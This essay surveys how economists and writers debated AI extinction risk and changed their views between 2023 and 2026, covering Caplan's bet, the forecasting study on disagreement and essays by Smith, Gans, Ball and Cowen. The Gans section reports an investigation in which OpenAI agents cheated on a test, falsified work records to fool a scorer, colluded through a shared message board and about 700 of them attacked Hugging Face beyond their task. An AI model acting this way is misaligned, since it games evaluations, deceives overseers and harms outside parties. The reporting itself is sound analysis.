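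If Yudkowsky borrowed the same amount elsewhere at a real rate of 2 percent, he would owe about $129 in 2030 whether or not the world survived. Under the bet with Caplan, he owes $200 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. The expected repayments are equal when the chance of survival is about 65 percent, so the bet is good for him only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 35 percent.

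The bet is therefore a poor test of most safety advocates' beliefs. Scott Alexander's 33 percent, spread evenly over 30 years, comes to about 16 percent over 13 years. Someone with his views should refuse these terms, and would have no reason to change their mind if Caplan wins. The lender must also trust the borrower to pay 13 years later, which is easier with $200 than with a sum large enough to matter.

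### Mowshowitz reads Cowen

Zvi Mowshowitz has been answering Tyler Cowen since Cowen's essay of March 2023. Mowshowitz goes through Cowen's interviews almost line by line, while Cowen tends to reply in a few sentences. Cowen had earlier used a post of links to dismiss Scott Alexander's charge of a Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

In early 2024 Mowshowitz annotated a long conversation between Cowen and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought Cowen was excellent on the history of economics and on a future where AI remains a useful tool at roughly human level, but much less convincing on AI that goes far beyond people. Cowen doubted that models would gain much from more intelligence after about "GPT-5.5", and he found decades of 10 percent growth implausible. But Cowen also wanted a few countries, led by America, to dominate AI, because he worried about what would happen if everyone had very destructive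 technology. Mowshowitz asked how AI could be strong enough to secure that dominance and still leave the economy fairly normal.

Cowen could answer that a weapon can decide a war without adding much to growth, as nuclear weapons did, so his position is less contradictory than Mowshowitz thought. But Cowen also predicted that AIs would trade with one another in their own currency. That would be a much larger change than a new weapon, and Mowshowitz had good reason to ask what would happen to people in such an economy.

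They also disputed what Mowshowitz had said about China. Cowen recalled him arguing that China would not compete, so America could shut AI down. Mowshowitz replied that he had only pointed out that China was imposing strict rules on its own developers, so America could adopt some rules without automatically losing. He said he had never claimed that America could stop forever without an agreement. Mowshowitz noticed that he and Cowen agreed surprisingly often about what governments should do, but he still had not found a way to discuss the most powerful AI with Cowen.

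### Smith, Shapira, Alexander and Pinker

Noah Smith and Liron Shapira argued in person, so each at least had to answer the other. In their first debate, in December 2025, Smith thought an AI that nobody had programmed to be good might change its own goals and become good, or at least harmless. He also expected people to keep plentiful, well-paid jobs. Shapira disagreed on both points. Smith put the chance of human extinction at 0.1 percent, and later said he would have put the chance of a collapse of civilization at about 1 percent.

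When Smith returned early in 2026, he put the chance of extinction or collapse at about 10 percent. Shapira congratulated him on the change, but the two had trouble agreeing on what had changed. When Shapira asked what he would have said a year earlier, Smith answered "probably about ten percent". He meant that he would have said so if he had known what AI agents would be able to do, and he said Shapira was bad at asking about conditional probabilities.

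Smith had not accepted Shapira's main argument. He still thought superintelligence was very unlikely to kill people, because it would have little reason to, and his new worry was that people would misuse AI. He and Shapira agreed that AI could become vastly superhuman and that civilization was badly prepared, but each treated the other's main worry as secondary. Smith is reassured when AI agents disobey, partly because a disobedient agent might refuse to help a murderer. Many safety advocates read the same incidents as evidence that developers can't control their systems.

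Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on September 20, 2026, after Pinker had repeatedly mocked fears of AI doom. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and argued that intelligence is not one quantity that can rise without limit, since every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied in October that GPT-6 was plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and listed occasions since 2019 when Pinker had doubted that the next models would be much better. By then an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, turned to Alexander's forecasts, including *AI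 2027*, a scenario Alexander had co-written that ends with AI exterminating humanity. He and his co-writers had called 2027 the most likely year for events to take off, though their median dates were later. Alexander had the stronger argument about capabilities, but a more intelligent system need not want to kill anyone, so this settles only part of the dispute. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, noticed that both men thought AI was dangerous and wanted governments to regulate it but not ban it.

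### Proof, history and motives

In all these exchanges, each side thought the other had to prove its case. Cowen put the burden of proof on the "worriers", and Hanson complained that foom required several unlikely assumptions at once. Safety advocates answer that anyone who builds something more capable than people should first show that it is safe.

The choice matters because it affects which steps people count. Suppose extinction requires six independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50 percent. The risk is then less than 2 percent. If survival instead requires six independent things to go right, each with a probability of 90 percent, the risk is about 47 percent, even though each step looks safer than in the first case. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. To settle which one applied, the debaters would have had to agree on which steps were necessary and whether they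 were independent, and they rarely did.

They also started from different kinds of evidence. Hanson and Cowen looked at how earlier technologies and economies had changed, while Yudkowsky and Shapira asked what a very capable system with the wrong goals would do. History is a good guide to most questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. But many of the questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, the cases where such rules work best. The check can't show whether advanced AI will be another such case.

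When arguments stalled, people often argued about motives instead. Some critics claim that AI companies warn about extinction to make their products look powerful, or to persuade governments to shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The survey may overrepresent worried researchers, but it is strong evidence that the fear is not just marketing.

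Safety advocates make similar accusations. Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting a wave of attacks on people who warned about AI, although he acknowledged that well-funded groups were spreading those warnings too. A person's motive is a reason to check their facts more carefully, but it provides very little evidence about the probability of extinction, especially when both sides have motives.

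Disputes about tone also got in the way. Pinker wrote in his September letter that he had called the doom scenarios preposterous, not the people who believed them. In his October reply, Alexander still called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Smith told Shapira that Shapira and Yudkowsky had achieved nothing in Washington because they spoke to policymakers as if they were writing on LessWrong. Shapira asked whether Smith was happy to see him fail. Smith's complaint may be good advice for a campaign, but an argument can be correct even if it annoys its audience.

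### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The views of specialists and superforecasters did not converge during the 2022 tournament, and Alexander later suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. By then, the Forecasting Research Institute had given a smaller group more time with those arguments. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it worked.

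The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts, argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls. The two people on each call had to summarize each other's views before looking for new questions. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

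They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives the median estimates.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
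| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but the debate probably caused little of that drop. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after GPT-4. Misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did, and most participants were satisfied with the people they had argued with.

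Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas and tested 33 of them with quick forecasts. No near-term crux explained much of the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

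Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. A skeptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.1 percent therefore can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the example of a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of an alarming event. If the event happens, the skeptic's estimate of the risk rises to about 3.4 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent. Whether the event will happen is an unusually informative question by the institute's measure, but even the higher risk estimate is far below 20 percent.

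Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected the same disagreement about history that had divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents, and were readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

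The study is good evidence that time, politeness and understanding are not enough to get such people to agree. It is less clear how far the result extends to other people. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, there were only 22 of them, and no comparison group skipped the discussions. People who have publicly defended a position for years might be even harder to persuade than anonymous forecasters. In other fields, adversarial collaborations seem to change some minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34 percent of answers described a change of belief, 24 percent described none, and most of the other answers were that it was complicated.

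People can also disagree widely about p(doom) without disagreeing as much about policy. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die than to a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high".

Most of the study's questions will have answers in 2030, the year Caplan's bet ends. The skeptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and AI agents have since broken into other companies' computers. That is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, though being able to break into a computer doesn't necessarily mean an agent can survive on its own or resist being shut down. The concerned group expected to become less worried if no AI system could do those things by 2030. Another question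 that both groups found among the most informative was whether their own peers would change their minds.

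## How did their views change from 2023 to 2026?

Noah Smith, Joshua Gans and Dean Ball became more worried about AI between 2023 and 2026, and each said the reason was new evidence rather than a debate with a safety advocate. Tyler Cowen changed his mind about what AI can do but stayed nearly as optimistic about where it will lead. John Cochrane still expects people to fix AI's problems as they appear.

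### Smith: from chatbots to engineered viruses

Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Smith argued that language models would not destroy the human race. He reasoned that they could only talk, so they would have to persuade people to kill themselves off or teach someone how to wipe out humanity.

By December 2025 he was writing about much stronger systems. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) admitted that he knew of no law of the universe that rules out a superintelligence killing everyone. He compared people who speculate about it to ants five million years ago wondering what humans would do to their anthills. But he was "not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity", and he objected to the idea of never building it. He wrote that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from almost any technology, and that a species too frightened to try agriculture would still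 be hunting and gathering.

Smith also thought that a superintelligence would probably choose to coexist with people, because smarter humans and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. That is weak support, since he compared a possible robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization, and the settlers came from the richer societies.

Smith's tone changed on February 13, 2026, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026). He wrote that AI could already win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and was taking over software engineering. People keep pets that are weaker than they are, he argued, but they will soon live beside something more intelligent than themselves. His pet rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger the day before, and he noted that a tiger would have killed him. He concluded that we will be "sleeping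 next to a tiger" for the rest of our lives.

When readers asked Noah Smith what had changed his mind, he replied a few days later in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. The simple answer, he wrote, was "I was in a worse mood," because his rabbit had been ill. He had always expected something more intelligent to replace humanity one day, and had only described it more glumly than usual. But he had also become much more worried about AI that kills people, for reasons unrelated to his mood.

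He wrote that in 2023 he had overlooked that computer code is also a language. A model can learn code much as it learns English, and code is easier in one respect because a computer can check whether a program works. Developers can give a model a huge number of programming tasks, run the code it writes and reward the programs that pass. The model can then write code, run it, read the result and try again until it finishes a job. Such an agent can act on any machine it can reach through software, whereas a chatbot can only give advice that a person has to act on.

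Smith called this "a big miss". Cowen had foreseen that AI would soon write much of the world's code, but he didn't treat that as a reason for alarm.

In the February post, Smith ranked three ways AI might destroy civilization. He worried least about an army of robots, because an AI would first need to control mines, chip factories and robot plants, and robots are still fairly crude.

Smith worried somewhat more about starvation. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and AI will soon write most of that software. A malicious update could stop the harvest, and by then there might be too few human programmers to repair the damage. Noahpinion cites an Anthropic experiment in which developers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about it than those who wrote the code by hand. Smith found some comfort in competition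 between AI companies, because people could ask one company's AI to fix what another's had broken.

Smith worried most about viruses. In his scenario, a terrorist gets around a model's safeguards, has it design many deadly viruses, and uses it to break into automated laboratories that can make them. Smith admitted that he isn't a biologist and didn't know whether this was possible, but he wrote that the thought of these viruses "is now keeping me up at night". He pointed to a test of practical laboratory problem-solving on which expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. The result is good evidence that a model can give expert advice, but a written test can't show that an amateur with a model could do the work.

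He had also become more pessimistic about economic forces. In his essay on jobs, he argued that they would protect workers, because AI's owners would have better uses for scarce computing power than replacing everyone. By February 2026 he expected "brute economic forces" to push people out of any process that runs more cheaply without them, including the supervision of dangerous laboratories. Both predictions could come true, since people could have well-paid jobs but no longer check what the machines are doing. But the second is hard to reconcile with relying on markets to keep AI safe.

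### Gans and the attack on Hugging Face

Gans's optimism had always been conditional. He thought that the AI systems capable of doing the most harm would also be among the most useful, so he wanted society to wait for evidence that harm was near before acting. On August 30, 2026, he wrote, "I think we are at that moment," and said it had come "much faster than I imagined".

A report from four days earlier, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), had persuaded him. It described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

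In July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them all with software. About 1,200 agents used the system as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

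The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they organized large joint projects to fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn how the scorer would react. Others worked on ways to falsify their records, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they checked. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned task, but joined it anyway.

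Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, and they did not examine the earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on the kind of records that the agents under investigation had been trying to falsify. They may therefore have missed some of what happened, but their main findings are unlikely to be wrong because they are based on thousands of messages and more than a thousand records.

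Safety advocates had long argued that a capable system might hide evidence and gain access to other computers because those steps help with almost any goal. These agents did both for a test score. An optimist can answer that the agents had no larger goal, and that the activity declined after many of their runs ended. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

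Gans's reaction is an example of the learning from small disasters that Smith had hoped for. But Gans wrote, "We don't have good options for dealing with it." He noted that AI companies had responded with an open letter asking for better security and more AI tools for defenders. The letter did not propose slowing AI development, although Gans thought OpenAI was doing that, since it had paused training of its latest models.

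### Gans and Acemoglu on confining AI

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects a series of questions about AI that Daron Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October, along with Gans's answer to each. Acemoglu first asked whether the problem was superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He suspected that the agents had done what their training rewarded, following measures of success that nobody could specify completely. He thought this made current AI "a brittle house of cards" that would malfunction more often as people demanded more of it.

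Gans replied that AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, as safety advocates had feared. He agreed with Acemoglu that a few people in AI companies choose what models aim for and that users may not notice the resulting biases. But he rejected what he took to be Acemoglu's remedy, "walls on use" that would keep AI within safe areas. He thought such walls would slow discovery and leave experiments to a small group. Under that policy, he wrote, most people would never have heard of AI. He admitted he was biased, since a very cautious regulator would surely have banned his own start-up's product.

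He then asked whether people could deal with the risks after they appeared instead of preventing them. "I am optimistic about that", he wrote, because people have learned to live with and manage other people, "with all their distortions".

This need not be a retreat from his August post, though it sounds like one, because a person can think that the time to act has come and still prefer secure testing to a list of permitted uses. Restrictions on use might not have stopped the July attack, which began in a test that OpenAI believed it had isolated. But his comparison with people is weak. Societies manage people partly by punishing them, and criminals can't be quickly copied the way AI agents can. More than 50 of OpenAI's agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message. Gans's own model of AI adoption also supports learning from use only if a regulator can withdraw a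 system that turns out to be harmful.

### Ball: from outside critic to OpenAI

When Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, he wrote that policy "should react to known facts" and promised that if new evidence of danger appeared, "you can bet I'll update my views". In October 2025, after drafting the AI Action Plan at the White House, he wrote that there was now enough evidence to justify "modest policy action". By May 2026 he was warning of "immediate risks to national security", and in July he joined OpenAI.

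At Harvard that October he was gloomier about the near future. The Harvard Crimson reported that he told the audience to expect AI-related attacks "to worsen in severity, scale, and speed". He predicted that much of the governance of frontier AI "will be built in a state of crisis", as governments respond to emergencies they failed to anticipate.

Ball largely kept his promise on misuse. He cited the kind of evidence he had asked for, and he changed his policy proposals as well as his tone. He first opposed SB 1047, then proposed a federal disclosure law, and later proposed certificates that governments might require of the largest developers. But he never said in advance how much evidence would be enough, so nobody can check whether he moved as far as he should have. He also didn't come to support a law like SB 1047, though in 2024 he had accepted such a law as a light remedy if AI became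 dangerous enough. He prefers private auditors to that bill's mix of state enforcement and lawsuits.

His views on loss of control changed less. In the spring of 2026 he was still "skeptical of 'existential risk'", with biology as his one exception. The attack on Hugging Face came later and is evidence about control more than about misuse, since nobody told the agents to do it. His prediction of worse incidents is somewhat of an update, but it doesn't show whether he now thinks AI systems could escape human control permanently.

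Ball's rule about evidence has changed more than his promise required. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed* argues that nobody can make good AI policy without some intuitions about what advanced AI will be like, and that writers should explain theirs. That fits badly with his earlier rule that policy should react only to known facts. The new approach is better, because Ball was already guessing about the future in 2024, and because a government that waits for known facts will write many of its rules after something has gone wrong, much as he predicted at Harvard.

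He spent most of the lecture attacking the AI industry's belief that machines must eventually run society. "I despise the silent consensus", he said. As evidence, he argued that people who held that belief five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is now if they had known what AI can do today.

This is good evidence that such people misjudge how fast AI displaces workers. It is much weaker evidence about who will be in charge in the end, because people could keep their jobs while machines gradually take over the important decisions. Ball acknowledged that he might be wrong, and that people might have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles if companies run by AI begin to outcompete human ones.

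Ball and Smith now disagree sharply about humanity's future. Smith thinks something will eventually replace humanity as the leading intelligence, and he hopes it will look after a "now-mostly-useless humanity", as the AIs do in Iain M. Banks's science fiction. Ball refuses to accept that future and wants people to use AI to become "a man expanded". Both are optimists about AI, but Smith's optimism doesn't require humans to stay in control.

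Ball's job at OpenAI may influence what he writes, but it is hard to say in which direction. His main change of view came nine months before OpenAI hired him. The belief he attacked in his lecture is common in the industry he now works in, but OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website, so the company evidently didn't find it very threatening. He had also told his readers that he might have to stay silent about OpenAI's unreleased products. One of the models in the July test was unreleased, so if he doesn't discuss the test, that isn't evidence of what he thinks about it.

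### What Cowen signed and what he kept

On July 13, 2026, economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab named the statement's organizers as Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford; Ajay Agrawal, who co-wrote *Prediction Machines* with Gans; Anton Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic; and Tom Cunningham of METR. The group wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in much less time. They cited risks such as large-scale job losses and benefits such as much higher living standards. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and steer it in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society".

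Tyler Cowen signed the economists' 2026 statement on AI. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he had argued that people worried about AI were too willing to empower the state against an uncertain risk. His signature is only weak evidence of a change of mind, because the statement committed him to very little. It proposes no law and doesn't mention extinction. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and attributed this to the statement's "tight and vague" wording.

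The signatories disagreed about what steering AI means. Acemoglu wrote in a post quoted by Axios that AI needs "a redirection" because companies are trying to displace people from meaningful work. That same month, Cowen defended automation's record against him on Conversations with Tyler.

Cowen also doesn't expect the future that the statement describes. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a speech from May in which Cowen said that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" and would raise growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, the economy would be only about 5 percent larger after ten years than it would have been without AI. Cowen thought even this could bring the $39 trillion national debt back to a manageable level, but it would be far less than a faster Industrial Revolution. He could sign the statement honestly because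 it says only that such a transformation could happen.

Much of Cowen's May speech repeated his 2023 essay. He had written in the essay that most living Americans had known only slow technological change, and in May he told his audience that none of them was "old enough to have lived through a radical technological revolution". In 2023 he expected the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", and in 2026 he still predicted "one of the most fantastic chapters of human history ever", with longer lives and better medicine.

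Cowen said more than before about the distress of adjusting to AI. He expected lawyers, consultants and financiers to lose status to people who are quicker to learn how AI works, and argued that those who lose status suffer more than the winners gain. Lichtenberg quoted him as saying that people would "feel disoriented and sometimes demoralized". Cowen had already shifted two-thirds of his working time from writing to mentoring, public speaking and other work with people.

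His view of AI's abilities changed much more. In early 2023 he dismissed the paper-clip scenario by saying that a language model "doesn't think", but in February 2026 he said that AI had begun to write its own code. He also became more willing to make forecasts. In his 2023 essay he recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI's long-run effects, but in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) predicted that growth would rise only gradually. He argued that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time, and that these industries, many of them run or subsidized by government, will be slow to use AI well. In May 2026 he estimated that government, health care, universities and nonprofits make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy.

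His defenders could say he was agnostic about the next century and is now forecasting the next decade. But if AI adoption follows patterns that an economist can identify in advance, some of AI's dangers may too, and he can't dismiss forecasts of those dangers simply because they are forecasts.

His view on extinction risk has hardly changed. The Book Haven quotes him as saying in 2023 that he had never been "convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". In August 2026 he was still challenging safety advocates to buy put options if they really expected a catastrophe.

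His co-blogger at Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok (2026), quoted the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson at length in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson thought that the Singularity, a period in which AI transforms everything at increasing speed, had already begun. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization, and he asked why anyone who had been wrong about it had not yet changed their mind. But he did not go as far as Yudkowsky, because he described the outcome as enormously uncertain. Tabarrok added no comment, so the post shows only that he considered the passage worth reading, not that Marginal Revolution had changed sides.

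### Evidence, incentives, mood or public opinion?

The timing suggests that these writers changed their views mainly because of evidence. Smith changed his views after the spread of agents that write software, Gans did so four days after the report on Hugging Face, and Ball did so after new findings about cyberattacks and biology.

Public alarm came too late to explain most of the change in views. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, described how one young employee's resignation set off a "global panic" in September 2026, which drew comments from a former president and calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies. Smith and Gans had written their posts by then. The panic could have influenced the tone of Ball's lecture. It could also have influenced Tabarrok's choice of what to quote, since the quotation appeared the day after Galloway's article. Smaller waves of worry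 came earlier, so public opinion may have played some part throughout.

Smith attributes the tone of one of his posts to his mood. Mood is a poor explanation for his fear of viruses, because he still described that fear in a separate conversation with Liron Shapira, where he put the risk of extinction or collapse at about 10 percent.

Ball's incentives are the hardest to judge, for the reasons already given. Gans's start-up gives him a reason to play down the dangers. His August post is more convincing because it went against that interest, and his October reply to Acemoglu deserves slightly more suspicion. Smith sells subscriptions, and frightening posts may sell more of them, but he also charged readers for his calm December post.

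Evidence alone can't fully explain the changes in their views, because Cochrane had access to much of it and did not change his mind. When Ryan Bourne interviewed him for Cato about the economists' statement, Cochrane pointed to an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent and plentiful job openings. He saw "no need to act now before you see it" and said that people could react to problems as they arose. Those figures support his view on jobs, but labor statistics can't measure the "unknown unknowns" that he ranked well above job losses among AI's risks.

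Gans and Cochrane had both recommended waiting. Gans was waiting for a sign that serious harm was close, while Cochrane wants to see the harm itself. A report that such harm is close can therefore convince Gans but not Cochrane. Experience with AI may also matter. Cochrane described himself as a "light user" who was waiting to see which model turned out best, whereas Gans has a company built on the technology. With so few people to compare, this is only a suggestion.

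Matthew Yglesias complained in Slow Boring that optimists call everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why these people don't behave as if the world were doomed. The label explains little about the views of Smith and Gans, who both now fear serious harm from AI but don't want to stop building it.

### Changes on capability, danger and policy

Cowen came to expect more of AI without becoming more afraid of it. Gans did become more afraid, but he didn't support strict rules. Ball changed his policy proposals the most of these writers.

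| | What AI can do | How dangerous it is | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Large change: from systems that only talk to agents that write and run software | Large change: from little fear of language models to about a 10 percent risk of extinction or collapse, mainly from engineered viruses | Small change: wants better protection against AI attacks, but mocked the call to "act now" |
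| Gans | Some change: agents that cooperate and deceive arrived sooner than he expected | Large change: from waiting for evidence to saying it had arrived | Small change: says people must act, but opposes confining AI to safe uses |
| Ball | Some change: always expected AI to improve, now sees dangerous abilities in current models | Large change on misuse, smaller change on loss of control | Large change: from opposing SB 1047 to national disclosure rules and possibly compulsory certificates for the largest developers |
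| Cowen | Large change: from a model that "doesn't think" to AI that writes its own code | Little change on extinction, more attention to the distress of adjusting | Small change: signed a vague call for preparation, still opposes slowing down |
| Cochrane | Little change: expects one of the defining technologies of the age | Little change | No change: wait, and fix problems as they appear |
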